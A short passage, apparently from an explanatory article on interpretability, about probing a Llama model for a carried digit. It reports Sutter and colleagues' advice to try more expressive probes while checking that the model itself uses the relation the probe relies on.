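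Finding a parasite feature also doesn't rule out the original hypothesis. Llama may still record the carried digit, but somewhere else or in a non-linear form, and the linear map would have missed it. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the model itself makes the connection the map relies on.
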